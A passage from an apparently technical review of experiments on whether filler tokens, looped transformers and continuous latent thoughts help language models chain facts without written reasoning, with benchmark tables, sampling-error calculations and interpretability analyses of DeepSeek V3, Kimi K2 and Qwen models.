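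Filler had mixed results on two other models. Qwen 3 480B improved from 43% to 47% on letter position but not on addition. The reasoning model Kimi K2.5 improved from 39% to 48% on two-fact addition and from 31% to 46% on the equations, with 1,000 questions in each condition.

Kimi K2.5 also scored higher with filler that it wrote itself. On the equations, it scored 28.7% without filler, 39.2% after writing 25 dots and 45.8% after writing 25 counting tokens. These figures come from the 927 of 1,300 replies that followed the required format. In most of the others, the model skipped the dots and answered immediately. It reasoned in words in only 1%, so hidden chains of thought can't explain the gain. But the excluded questions might have been harder than average, which would inflate the remaining scores.

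The result for DeepSeek V3 seems to contradict Leviathan and colleagues' finding that dots did not help that model, but the tests differed. Leviathan and colleagues used standard benchmarks, such as school science questions, and told the model that the dots were irrelevant. Brauer and colleagues used short questions with a clear intermediate result and showed the model solved examples that contained filler. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time to find out which matters.

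### Sampling error

DeepSeek V3's gain on letter position, from 61% to 70%, rests on 637 questions. If the runs with and without filler were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.61 \times 0.39}{637} + \frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{637}} \approx 0.027$$

or about 2.7 points. The gain of 9 points is more than three times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 4 to 14 points.

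But the runs used the same questions, so they were not independent. The model gets some capitals right with or without filler, and others wrong either way. These questions contribute nothing to the difference, yet the formula includes the variation among them as noise. A paired test, such as McNemar's, uses only the questions whose answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

For example, suppose filler corrected 100 of the 637 answers and spoiled 43. The net gain would still be 57 questions, or 9 points, but its standard error would be only about 1.8 points. The figure of 2.7 is higher because about 290 answers would have changed between two independent runs.

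With counting filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on 1,500 two-fact addition questions rose from 21.1% to 24.1%. This gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Filler changed 135 answers from wrong to right, and McNemar's test, which pairs the two answers to each question, gave a p-value of about 0.0005. That p-value implies that roughly 85 answers changed from right to wrong. Without pairing, the evidence would be barely convincing, because the gain is only twice the standard error of 1.5 points expected for independent runs.

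Neither calculation accounts for questions that share a fact. In the letter-position task, the same chemical element can appear in three questions, which ask for the second, third and last letter of its name. If the model can't identify element 74, it will probably miss all three, so 637 questions provide somewhat less evidence than 637 unrelated ones would.

### Extra computation or a prompt cue?

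Language models are sensitive to the details of a prompt. A row of numbers before the answer might therefore work as a signal that the question is difficult or that a correct answer is expected, without the model computing anything useful at the extra positions. Greenblatt tested this by changing the explanation that accompanied the filler:

| Prompt for Opus 4.5 | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% |
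| Filler, described as extra space to process the problem | 51.1% |
| Filler, with no explanation | 50.4% |
| Filler, described as "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |
| The usual explanation, but no filler | 45.8% |

The numbers made a difference, but the explanation made almost none. Baherwani and colleagues also removed the explanation in their tests of Opus 4.5. With filler but no explanation, the model solved 80.8% of four-digit multiplications, compared with 80.7% with both and 71.8% without filler.

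These controls rule out the explanation as the cause, but the numbers themselves could still be a cue. If so, they should also raise accuracy when placed before the question, where Brauer and colleagues saw no gain. Baherwani and colleagues found that with filler before the question, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose 1.6 points on multiplication and fell 1.6 points on multi-step arithmetic. With filler after the question, it rose 8.9 and 6.7 points. A cue might work better close to the answer, but it is hard to see why it would have almost no effect earlier. Extra computation easily explains the difference, because the attention mask prevents filler tokens from attending to a question that comes after them.

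On one-fact addition, DeepSeek V3's accuracy levelled off about 10 points lower with scrambled numbers or letters as filler than with ordered ones, though still above its accuracy without filler. A scrambled alphabet has as many positions as an ordered one, so the number of positions can't be the only thing that matters. Perhaps predicting the next item takes up more of the model's computation when the sequence is scrambled than when it is familiar.

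In some models the kind of filler matters far more. Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6% of the multiplications without filler and 92.1% after a row of Fibonacci numbers, but almost none after a list of animals or fruits. The word lists clearly acted as a harmful cue, making the model abandon the short answer format and produce very long replies.

Baherwani and colleagues also found a gain that computation on the question at the filler positions can't explain. With no solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication rose from 57.3% to 60.9% when counting numbers were added as filler before the answer. The gain persisted when they blocked attention from the filler to everything before it, so that no filler position could receive the numbers to be multiplied. They suggest that filler may change how the model distributes its attention, or that moving the answer to a later position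 has an effect of its own.

That gain was only 3.6 points, in one model and one kind of prompt, but it means that a small improvement with filler doesn't by itself prove that a model used the extra positions to work on the question. The result doesn't undermine the larger gains in Opus 4.5, which almost disappeared when the filler came before the question, or those in DeepSeek V3, whose answers change when researchers replace the hidden vectors at the filler positions.

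### Replications and failures in other models

Baherwani and colleagues provide the broadest independent check. They tested 13 models on 1,000 four-digit multiplications and 1,000 arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations, with ten solved examples and the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. For ten of the models, they could start the reply with "Answer:", which prevents written reasoning:

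| Model | Multi-step arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% → 12.6% | 31.5% → 35.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% → 22.8% | 92.0% → 95.1% |
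| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% → 16.0% | 99.3% → 99.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |

With filler, the Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash gained 9 to 11 points on multi-step arithmetic. None of the seven open models clearly improved on that task, although four improved on multiplication. GLM-5, one of the newer models, showed no significant improvement on either task, so newer models do not necessarily make better use of filler.

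With filler, Kimi K2.5 improved by 15 points on the equations of Brauer and colleagues but not at all on the nested arithmetic here, although both tasks consist of several small calculations. This may be partly because filler helps only with problems a model can almost solve. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a model needs some minimum ability, because Qwen3.5-397B solved about 1% of the arithmetic problems in one of their set-ups and no kind of filler changed that. GPT-5.5, by contrast, already solved over 98% of both sets without filler, so it had almost no room to improve.

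They also tried to strengthen the effect in Qwen3-235B by training it with filler. Reinforcement learning biased the model strongly toward certain kinds of filler, such as colours and fruits, but neither it nor ordinary fine-tuning produced an advantage that lasted at test time.

The provider of three closed models does not let users write the start of the reply, so an opening such as "Answer:" could not be used to stop these models from reasoning in writing. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, appeared to improve from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic, by far the largest gain in the study. But when asked to write counting filler, it wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of its replies. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those replies, which left mainly the problems that the model found easy enough to answer at once. They measured this distortion in Opus 4.5, which reasoned in writing in 61% of its replies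 when nothing prevented it. Its accuracy on the remaining problems was 67%, compared with 57% to 58% when the reply began with "Answer:". Discarding replies had therefore added about 10 points, nearly as much as the gain from filler.

### Which of these tasks chain facts?

The study by Baherwani and colleagues supports the claim that filler can help, but it did not test two-hop questions. Its tasks were multiplication and nested arithmetic, which do not involve stored facts. The tasks of Brauer and colleagues are, to varying degrees, more like two-hop questions.

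DeepSeek V3's smallest gain was on two-fact addition, even though this task needs two parallel lookups and so should benefit most from extra width. The addition itself may be the difficult part. When the model fails, both atomic numbers are often readable in its hidden vectors, but their sum is not.

The steps of one-fact addition must happen in order, as in a two-hop question, since the model can't add 93 to Mozart's age at death before it has retrieved the age. But the second step takes only a general skill, addition, whereas the Imagine question requires the model to know a second fact, about John Lennon.

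The letter-position task is the closest of the four to a two-hop question. To find the last letter of the capital of Haryana, the model must identify Chandigarh, which the question does not name, and then find the last letter of that name, "h". The spelling is arguably a stored fact too, because models receive tokens instead of letters, so nothing in the prompt shows how Chandigarh ends.

However, spelling is an easier second step than looking up a particular person's spouse, because it is the same operation for every name and a model learns it from all kinds of text. The training studies suggest that a model often fails at the second hop because its upper layers have never learned the specific fact. A gain on spelling does not show that filler can overcome that problem.

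The gain may also come from the first step. Brauer and colleagues describe checking that the model knows each fact, but only for one-fact addition. With ten dots, DeepSeek V3 correctly answered 83% of the letter questions about elements but 60% of those about capitals. Some of its errors on capitals seem to come from failing to retrieve the city. If filler makes this single lookup more reliable, accuracy will rise even if the model is no better at using the result.

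The system of equations has the longest chain and produced the largest gain, which might seem to suggest that filler does add serial steps. In the example in the table, the obvious method takes four steps, from 50 to 100, 79, 158 and finally 129. DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers, so the whole chain may already fit into one pass. There is also a shorter method:

$$2 \times (2 \times 50 - 21) - 29 = 4 \times 50 - (2 \times 21 + 29) = 200 - 71 = 129$$

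A model could work out the 200 and the 71 in parallel and then subtract. Extra width can therefore shorten a chain of simple arithmetic, because the rules of arithmetic allow the steps to be rearranged. The steps in a chain of arbitrary stored facts can't be rearranged this way.

### Filler on questions with several stored facts

In the most striking result on chained facts, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%, according to Brauer and colleagues, who cite Greenblatt. These questions require each lookup to use the answer from the one before, so this result is more relevant than any from the four tasks above.

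But accuracy could rise from 18% to 34% without any improvement in chaining. If each of the three hops succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, accuracy is *p*³, and filler would only have to make each lookup more reliable, raising *p* from 0.56 to 0.70. This explanation is plausible because filler also helped DeepSeek V3 on one-fact addition, where the model had learned the facts but often failed to use them.

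Gemini 3 Pro is also a closed model, so researchers cannot inspect its hidden vectors to see whether it forms the intermediate results at the filler positions, and they can't rule out that its developer trained it on something similar to filler. Stopping the model from reasoning in writing is also difficult. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* always gives Gemini models 20 solved examples for this reason. It omits Gemini models from its graph of accuracy against filler length because they return written reasoning much more often in some settings. If filler changes how often a model reasons in writing, and the experimenter discards those replies, the remaining questions will differ between the conditions with and without filler. The Opus 4.6 case shows how large the resulting error can be, but it does not show that this error affected the three-hop figure.

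For the models in that graph, two-hop accuracy rises smoothly as the prompt contains more filler or repetitions of the question. This is the most direct evidence that filler helps finished models with two-hop questions. It comes from a blog post by one researcher, and no independent group appears to have repeated the test on questions that chain two stored facts.

The facts in these questions are real, unlike those invented by Balesni and colleagues, so a model could in principle have learned a combined fact in training. This is unlikely for the question about Tesla's age and the matching element, since few writers would have had reason to connect the two. Guessing is a greater concern. Most people die between the ages of 50 and 95, so the answer is usually one of a few dozen elements.

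A stronger test would add the same filler to the separate one-hop questions. If filler raised the accuracy of each lookup from 80% to 90%, two-hop accuracy would rise from 64% to 81% without the model getting better at passing the result of one lookup to the next. Only a larger gain would suggest that the extra positions help with chaining. Even then, one-hop accuracy is an imperfect baseline, because recall can be weaker or happen later when the fact is part of a longer question.

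## Inside the model: what the filler positions hold

Researchers can examine an open model's hidden vectors to study what, if anything, it computes at the filler positions, which higher accuracy with filler does not show. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts methods for doing this for non-experts, distinguishes methods that read the vectors to show what a model represents from those that change the vectors to show what it uses.

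Brauer and colleagues did both with DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) had already applied the logit lens to filler positions, but in models trained to solve 3SUM with filler. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 have no known training of that kind. To fit them in memory, Brauer and colleagues used versions with most weights rounded to 4 bits, after checking that filler still raised the accuracy of these versions.

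### Where the answer position attends

Each attention head's weights add up to 100%, so attention to the filler leaves less for other positions. Brauer and colleagues used 100 one-fact additions per condition to measure how much attention each part of the prompt receives from the answer position, where the model chooses its answer.

With or without filler, about 70% to 90% of the attention went to the instruction and the solved examples. Filler changed how the model divided the rest. Without it, attention to the question peaked at 15.8%, in layer 40 of DeepSeek V3's roughly 60 layers. With filler, the question received 3% to 4% in that layer, while the filler received 13% when it was ten dots long and 18% when it was 100. The filler positions gave 5% to 12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers, and later filler positions gave 19% to 23% to earlier filler.

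Judging by attention weights, information about the question seems to reach the answer mostly through the filler, but this is weak evidence. Models often direct spare attention to positions that pass on almost no information (attention sinks), and 100 extra positions will probably attract some attention whatever they contain.

### Reading two numbers and their sum

Brauer and colleagues studied two-fact additions with ten filler dots. They applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position to turn each hidden vector into a ranking of all tokens. They considered only the numbers in each ranking and counted how often the highest-ranked one was exactly the number they were looking for.

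When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the first element's atomic number was clearest at the start of the filler and the second element's number further along. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. These are the places where each value was easiest to read, in 244 correctly answered questions:

| Value | Position | Layer | Share of questions in which it was the top number |
|---|---|---|---|
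| First element's atomic number | The label "Filler:" before the dots | 50 | 79% |
| Second element's atomic number | One of the dots | 51 | 58% |
| Sum | The answer position | 59 | 89% |

The first atomic number was clearest at the label, not at a dot. Like the dots, the label comes after the question and has no bearing on it, so it gives the model another position in which to compute. Without filler, the sum was again easy to read at the answer position, but the two atomic numbers were faint there and did not appear in separate places.

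Computing these averages requires knowing which numbers to look for. To examine a single question without that knowledge, Brauer and colleagues took each token's probability on that question, subtracted its average across all questions, summed the differences over the filler positions in layers 30 to 60, and listed the 50 highest-scoring tokens. One list begins with the Chinese character for boron, "Neptune", "filler", "93", a Chinese token meaning "number five", "5", "Np" and "Californ".

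The question evidently asked for the atomic numbers of boron (5) and neptunium (93). If it named boron first and followed the average pattern, 5 would be clearest at the label around layer 50, 93 at a later dot around layer 51, and their sum, 98, at the answer position by layer 59. Element 98 is californium, which the question did not mention, so "Californ" may have come from the sum.

Brauer and colleagues then gave each list, without the question, to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked it to identify the hidden values. These are the results for questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly:

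| Task | Hidden value | Among the top two tokens of its kind | Among Sonnet's top two guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | The retrieved number | 85% | 94% |
| Two-fact addition | Both atomic numbers | 35% | 82% |
| Letter position | The element or city | 67% | 93% |
| System of equations | The variable in the question | 82% | 83% |

Kimi K2's hidden vectors were easier to read on two-fact addition, where both numbers were in the top two in 74% of cases. Sonnet's higher scores depend partly on clues such as element names. When Sonnet was given only the numbers from DeepSeek V3's lists, its score on two-fact addition fell from 82% to 36%.

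In wrong answers to two-fact additions, both atomic numbers were still readable but the sum was mostly missing. It was among the top two numbers at the filler positions in 22% of DeepSeek V3's correct answers and 2% of its wrong ones. The model therefore usually fails before the answer position, when it has to combine the numbers. That fits the small gain from filler on this task. A missing sum at the answer position would mean little, because the model answers with whichever token ranks highest there.

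The logit lens can detect a value only when its vector resembles the model's output, and it is unreliable in lower layers. An atomic number becomes easy to read at layer 50, but the model may retrieve it in a different layer. Brauer and colleagues also tried a Jacobian lens, which accounts for how changing a vector affects the layers above. Each value was clearest in the same place with this lens. A more precise 8-bit version of DeepSeek V3 gave similar results, except that the second number was clearest four positions later.

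### Transplanting the filler

Each position makes information available to later positions through two sets of numbers in every layer. Its keys determine how much attention it attracts, and its values are what it passes on. Models store both in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them for every new token.

Brauer and colleagues used this cache to test whether answers depend on the filler. Suppose the target question asks for Mozart's age at death (35) plus 93, and a donor question asks for the atomic number of silicon (14) plus 93. After the model processes both, the researchers replace the keys and values at the target's filler positions with the donor's, in every layer, and let the model answer the target question. The right answer is still 128, but if the model relies on the filler, the donor's answer, 107, should become more likely.

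They measured the donor answer's rank among the roughly 129,000 tokens that DeepSeek V3 can produce:

| Task and filler | Pairs | Rank before | Rank after | Model gave the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition, 100 dots | 500 | 96 | 11 | 13% |
| System of equations, 100 dots | 409 | 236 | 15 | 6% |
| Two-fact addition with different first elements, 50 dots | 405 | 88 | 18 | 7% |
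| Two-fact addition with different second elements, 50 dots | 436 | 90 | About 32 | 3% |

The changes in rank are far larger than their margins of error. In one-fact addition, for example, the 95% interval for the rank is 81 to 108 before the transplant and 8 to 13 after it. But at rank 11, the donor's answer is still behind ten other tokens. In the equations, the transplant changed the model's answer in 35% of cases, usually to a number that was wrong for both questions. The answer position can still attend to the target question directly, so it probably receives conflicting information.

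Brauer and colleagues then tested whether it mattered which filler positions they replaced. In the two-fact questions with 50 dots, the filler took up 53 positions, including the label. The first element's number was readable at 12 of them, meaning it was the top number in more than 15% of correct answers in at least one layer. Replacing only those 12 positions moved the donor's answer up 65 places, compared with 70 for the whole filler. Replacing the other 41 moved it up 12 places and never made the model give the donor's answer. The second element's number was readable at 16 positions, and those positions accounted for 85% of the effect.

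So the values found by the logit lens are in positions that matter for the answer. The transplants don't show how far the computation has gone there. The donor and target questions both add 93, so 107 would become more likely whether the dots contained silicon's number or the finished sum. The position test makes the finished sum a less likely explanation, because the sum mostly appears just before the answer, while most of the effect came from positions that encode a single atomic number.

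A stricter test would also change the second step. If the donor question asked for silicon's atomic number plus 20, while the target still asked for Mozart's age plus 93, an answer of 107 would mean that the model had taken the 14 from the dots and added the target's 93. Even this would not show where the model looked up the 14, because it could have done so at the end of the question and then copied the result to the dots.

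### Filler that cannot attend to the question

Results from Qwen3-235B are less clear-cut. Baherwani and colleagues asked the model to count the variables in a short piece of code. A list of animals used as filler improved its accuracy much more than Fibonacci numbers did. They then ran the model with Fibonacci filler and replaced the hidden vectors at the filler positions with those from a run with animals, one layer at a time. Replacing the vectors at any of the first 30 of 94 layers restored over 90% of the difference in accuracy. Replacing them at layer 50 restored 54%, and replacing them at layer 70 or above restored none.

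Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises in the early layers. However, replacing all the filler vectors at the bottom of the model is practically the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animals, so nearly full recovery is expected there. The decline at higher layers is more informative because it suggests that by layer 70 the answer position has already received whatever it uses from the filler. Replacing a single position had no effect, so the useful information must be spread across many positions, as in DeepSeek V3.

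They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from hidden vectors averaged over the whole filler. At layer 75, the probes were right 70% of the time with animals and 55% with Fibonacci numbers, compared with 20% for guessing. The animal filler therefore contained more information about the answer, but a probe can find information that the model does not use.

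Baherwani and colleagues also blocked individual attention routes on multiplication, where Qwen3-235B's gain had persisted when everything before the filler was blocked. In one set of runs without solved examples, using counting numbers as filler raised accuracy from 42.1% to 50.4%, and accuracy was still 49.5% when the filler could not attend to the question. In another set of runs, blocking attention among the filler positions lowered accuracy from 50.8% to 48.1%. With 1,000 problems, differences of one to three points may be due to chance.

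Blocking the flow of information from the question to the filler while DeepSeek V3 answers factual questions would show how much of its gain depends on that flow. The transplants can't show this because they replace the information in the filler instead of blocking it.

### Why the equations gain most

DeepSeek V3 gained the most from filler on the equations, even though each step in the obvious method needs the result of the previous one. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) notes that all the extra computation takes place within one forward pass, so extra serial depth can't explain the gain.

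In the example with the variables bec and cad, the values run from 50 to 100, 79, 158 and 129. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to find where such values appear on average, with 500 examples in each of three conditions:

| Condition | Where the values appear |
|---|---|
| No filler | At the answer position, with earlier values in lower layers and the answer in higher ones |
| 25 dots | At different positions across the filler, in the same order from lower to higher layers |
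| Written reasoning | Each value just before the position where the model writes it |

Without filler, the model can already do both hops in a single forward pass, and it answers about three in ten questions correctly. Filler dots spread the same two hops over more token positions, whereas written reasoning starts each step again from the bottom layer.

Additional columns could still make each step more reliable. Without filler, the answer position has to match nonsense names with their values, ignore irrelevant variables and keep track of one result while it computes the next. With dots, the model can hold some of this information elsewhere or repeat a step at several positions. If all four steps are equally likely to succeed and don't affect one another, the accuracies imply these success rates per step:

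$$0.31^{1/4} \approx 0.75 \qquad\qquad 0.61^{1/4} \approx 0.88$$

An improvement of 13 points per step would therefore nearly double accuracy over four steps. One-fact addition has two steps, a lookup and a sum, and its rise from 54% to 72% corresponds to an improvement from about 73% to 85% per step. This calculation is rough, and it does not fit two-fact addition, where the sum seems to be the obstacle. But it shows that a large gain on a long chain does not require extra depth.

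The decoded values also make it less likely that the model shortens the chain by computing 200 and 71 in parallel, since that method never needs 79 or 158. Across 1,824 correct answers with filler, the value corresponding to 79 ranked in the top five numbers 95% of the time, and the value corresponding to 158 did so 86% of the time. When the value corresponding to 79 did not rank first, the top number was unrelated to the problem in only 5% of cases.

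Other parallel methods remain possible. With only five variables, DeepSeek V3 could apply the question's arithmetic to all of them and then select the result for "cad", much as *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* suggests. The averaged maps track only the values on the correct chain, so they wouldn't show the discarded results.

Averaging can also create a pattern that doesn't appear in any single question. Suppose 79 and 158 both appeared at the third dot in half of the questions and at the fifteenth dot in the rest. The average would show them at both positions, although the model used only one for each question. The maps can't show that the 158 at one dot came from the 79 at another. Brauer and colleagues describe the comparison with written reasoning as a visual one on a single task and do not claim that the model uses a different algorithm in each case.

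The evidence best fits the explanation that filler tokens help the model use its existing layers more reliably. But this would not help with a question about Lennon's spouse if the model identified Lennon in layers after those that store information about his marriage.

### The bridge in the letter-position task

The letter-position task is the most like a two-hop question, but it has the least evidence. For this task, Brauer and colleagues report only whether their list of 50 tokens reveals the bridge entity, such as Chandigarh when the question asks for the last letter of Haryana's capital. They report no transplants and no logit-lens map by layer and position.

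In correct answers, the name of the element or city was among the top two word tokens in 67% of cases for DeepSeek V3 and 62% for Kimi K2. This measure counts English or Chinese names and sufficiently long parts of them. When Brauer and colleagues gave the language models that interpreted the lists a list from a different question, the models' success rate fell to about 1%, so the lists do contain information about the particular question.

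The 67% is a safer figure than Sonnet's 93%, because Sonnet could supply the capital from its own knowledge if a list contained "Haryana" but not "Chandigarh". Brauer and colleagues tested for this kind of inference only on two-fact addition. When they replaced both atomic numbers in DeepSeek V3's lists with random numbers but left the element names, Sonnet still identified both atomic numbers in 39% of cases.

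Wrong answers help to locate the failure. With ten dots, the name was among the top two word tokens in these shares of the questions:

| Model and question | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, elements | 77% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V3, capitals | 58% | 48% |
| Kimi K2, elements | 68% | 65% |
| Kimi K2, capitals | 58% | 42% |

For elements, the bridge was about as readable in wrong answers as in correct ones, although each model gave fewer than 50 wrong answers. These errors seem to happen mostly in the second step, when the model has to find a letter in a name it has already retrieved. For capitals, the first lookup sometimes fails as well. Filler therefore doesn't remove the familiar problem of models identifying the bridge but failing to use it.

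None of this shows that filler helps the model pass the bridge on to the second step. Brauer and colleagues do not report how readable the name is without filler. Their lists also combine all positions and many layers, so they do not show whether the name appears before the letter.

The stricter kind of transplant could test this directly. Suppose the donor question asks for the second letter of element 74 (tungsten) and the target question asks for the third letter of element 6 (carbon). If the transplant changed the answer from "r" to "n", the third letter of "tungsten", the model would have taken the element from the filler and carried out the second step itself. Researchers could apply the same test to questions whose second step is to recall another stored fact about the bridge, such as a person's spouse.

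## Experiments that add serial steps instead

A model can gain serial steps without writing out its reasoning in words. It can run its layers more than once, take one of its own hidden vectors as the next input, or write tokens that have no verbal meaning. Unlike pause and filler tokens, these methods lengthen the longest chain of computation. Experiments with them therefore show how much of the difficulty with two-hop questions comes from a lack of depth.

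### Running the same layers again

In a looped transformer, the vector that comes out at the top of each column goes back in at the bottom of the same column, and the model runs the same layers again. With L layers and K passes, the longest chain of computation is

$$D = K \cdot L$$

Running a 32-layer model twice gives it a serial depth of 64 layers without adding weights or positions. Suppose the model stores marriage facts in layers 8 to 18 but doesn't identify Lennon until layer 20. The second pass carries that result through layers 8 to 18, where the model can look up his spouse. Both hops can use every stored fact, so the model doesn't need a second copy in its upper layers. Back-patching does much the same by hand to a model that is already trained, whereas a looped model is trained with the repetition.

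*DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a small looped model, which runs its layers twice, on two separate groups of 500 invented entities. Ten facts linked each entity to others in its group. The model trained on all 10,000 facts, but its 10,000 two-hop training questions covered only the first group. It then correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about the first group and 8.3% of questions about the second, whose entities had never been the intermediate entity in a training question. A model without the loop correctly answered fewer than 20% of the questions about the first group and almost none about the second.

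The looped model could recall every fact in one pass, and after the first pass of a two-hop question it gave the correct bridge a probability of almost 1, even for the second group. But the vector that contained the bridge had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the bridge's input embedding, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated.

Fu and colleagues then changed this vector between the two passes, without any retraining:

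$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\, e$$

Here *h* is the vector that contains the bridge, and *e* is the normalised input embedding of the model's top-ranked token at that position. With α = 0.1, accuracy on the second group rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With α at about 0.5, accuracy on both groups was close to 100%.

Shi had found that moving the bridge towards its input embedding did not help in pretrained models. The two results are compatible because in Shi's models the second lookup started partway through the layers. In a loop, the bridge enters at the bottom, where the model has learned to read input embeddings.

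### Passing on the bridge as a token embedding

Zhang and Chen used the same kind of invented world but wrote its facts as sentences in a tiny language. In the Imagine example, a single fact would read "Imagine's performer is Lennon" and a two-hop sentence would read "Imagine's performer's spouse is Ono". This let them compare answer-only training, in which the model learns to predict only the last entity in each sentence, with next-token training, in which it learns to predict every token, as language models normally do.

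The experiments tested three existing designs: a standard transformer with eight layers, a model that runs four layers twice, and DiscoLoop, which Fu and colleagues based on their own finding. None ever exceeded 1.2% accuracy on questions with unseen bridges, with either kind of training.

Zhang and Chen therefore built a family of looped models called Baton. After the first pass, a Baton model converts its prediction at each position back into an embedding:

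$$\phi(h) = \sum_v q(v \mid h)\, W_v$$

In this formula, *q* is the probability that the model gives to token *v*, and *W* with subscript *v* is that token's embedding. If the model is almost certain of "Lennon", the sum is almost exactly Lennon's embedding. The model writes the sum into an extra slot, which later positions can attend to in the second pass. The second lookup then works much as if the question had named Lennon.

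The three variants differ in where they compute the bridge. Baton-H uses the ordinary vector at each position. Baton-Q and Baton-Q₀ use an additional vector that has no training target of its own. These are their accuracies on unseen bridges, averaged over four to six runs:

| Variant | Answer-only: highest | Answer-only: end of training | Next-token: highest | Next-token: end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
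| Baton-H | 100% | 96% or more in every run | 0% | 0% |
| Baton-Q | 85% | 29% | 69% | 12% |
| Baton-Q₀ | 99% | 99% | 78% | 49% |

Zhang and Chen also tested whether the form of the bridge matters by changing Baton-Q₀ so that the slot received the hidden vector, rescaled to the usual length of an embedding, instead of the embedding. The number of passes and positions stayed the same, and the first pass still predicted the right bridge for at least 99.9% of the questions. Accuracy on unseen bridges fell from 99% to 2%, while accuracy on familiar bridges stayed above 90%. They had predicted the failure on unseen bridges before running the test. Added depth is therefore not enough if the second lookup has not learned to use the bridge in the form it receives.

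### Why training on every token causes trouble

Baton-H fails under next-token training because, at the position where the model needs the bridge, it is trained to predict the next word of the text. After "Imagine's performer's", the next word is "spouse", so training pushes the vector there to predict "spouse" instead of "Lennon". When Zhang and Chen removed this one target from the two-hop sentences, all four runs learned to answer questions with unseen bridges. Their accuracy peaked between 81% and 98% but later fell to 13% or less.

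Baton-Q₀ avoids this conflict, but its accuracy also rises and then declines. At the end of training, accuracy ranged from 14% to 86% across the six runs. The model still recalled all the single facts about the second group, and in almost every run it wrote the right bridge into the slot for at least 86% of the questions. Inserting the correct bridge by hand raised accuracy by at most 18 points, so most of the loss happens in the second lookup.

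Part of the decline comes from chance patterns in the training sentences, such as which relations follow a given description. Replacing the targets with ones that did not depend on these patterns raised the average peak to 93%, but accuracy still fell afterwards. Accuracy stayed at 99% to 100% only when Zhang and Chen also removed every target except the answer from the two-hop sentences. They do not know how the other targets damage the second lookup.

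DiscoLoop fails for a different reason. Fu and colleagues report nearly perfect accuracy for it, but none of Zhang and Chen's 32 training runs succeeded on unseen bridges. DiscoLoop feeds its prediction back at every position, including the answer position. In Zhang and Chen's runs, the first pass memorised the answers to the training questions, and the second pass copied them. When they replaced the fed-back answer with a wrong entity, the model gave that entity in 99% of training questions. When they removed the feedback at the answer position, two runs reached 97% and 100% on unseen bridges. They could not determine which unreported setting had prevented this copying in the original experiments.

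All of these models are tiny, with a few million parameters, and use only one sentence pattern. Both studies are preprints. Zhang and colleagues found that one extra pass also helped with unseen combinations in natural-language tasks, but they tried only one loop and a simple training method.

### Looped models on longer chains

Ordinary looped models can chain facts when their training data contain enough two-hop sentences. Zhang and Chen trained on two or four such sentences for each fact in the first group. They cite two earlier studies in which looped models succeeded on unseen bridges after training on about 7 and 13 sentences per fact.

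In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) examined models from one of those studies. The models run four layers repeatedly, and the bridge entities became readable one after another, in the order of the chain. A version trained with six passes needed four passes (16 layers) to answer 80% of six-hop questions, and all six (24 layers) for twelve-hop questions.

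They also tested whether the model uses these bridges. On ten-hop questions, they replaced the part of one vector that encodes the current entity with the corresponding part from a question that had reached a different entity. The later bridges and the final answer changed to those that follow from the new entity. When the replacement came from a question that had reached the same entity by another route, the answer stayed the same in over 99.5% of cases. These results are much stronger evidence of chaining than a readable bridge alone.

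However, recalling one fact from a large store can use up most of the added depth. Massoli and colleagues trained separate looped models on biographies of invented people and measured when single facts became almost fully readable. With 20,000 people, this happened halfway through four passes, but with 100,000 people it happened only near the end, which would leave little room for a second lookup. The delay disappeared when they trained the model to give the answer after every pass.

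*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) examines looping in Ouro, a family of larger pretrained language models that run their 24 or 48 layers four times. A model got some two-hop questions wrong after the first pass but right after the third. But the prompt contained both facts, such as which box is Bob's and what colour that box is, so the model did not have to recall either from its weights.

### A hidden vector as the next input

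Continuous chain of thought, also called latent chain of thought, adds depth much as writing does. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut. After the model processes the question, it uses the hidden vector at the top of the last column, called a continuous thought, as the input to the next column instead of choosing a word. After a fixed number of these thoughts, the model returns to ordinary text and answers.

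A continuous thought and a pause token both add a column, but they start from different inputs. The comparison below uses the same 32-layer model, which identifies Lennon by layer 20 and stores marriages in layers 8 to 18:

| | Pause token | Continuous thought |
|---|---|---|
| Input at the bottom of the new column | The same embedding for every question | The vector from the top of the previous column, which may contain Lennon |
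| First layer of the new column that can use Lennon | 21 | 1 |
| Layers that store marriages | Already passed | Still ahead |
| Longest chain with ten such tokens | 32 layers | 352 layers |
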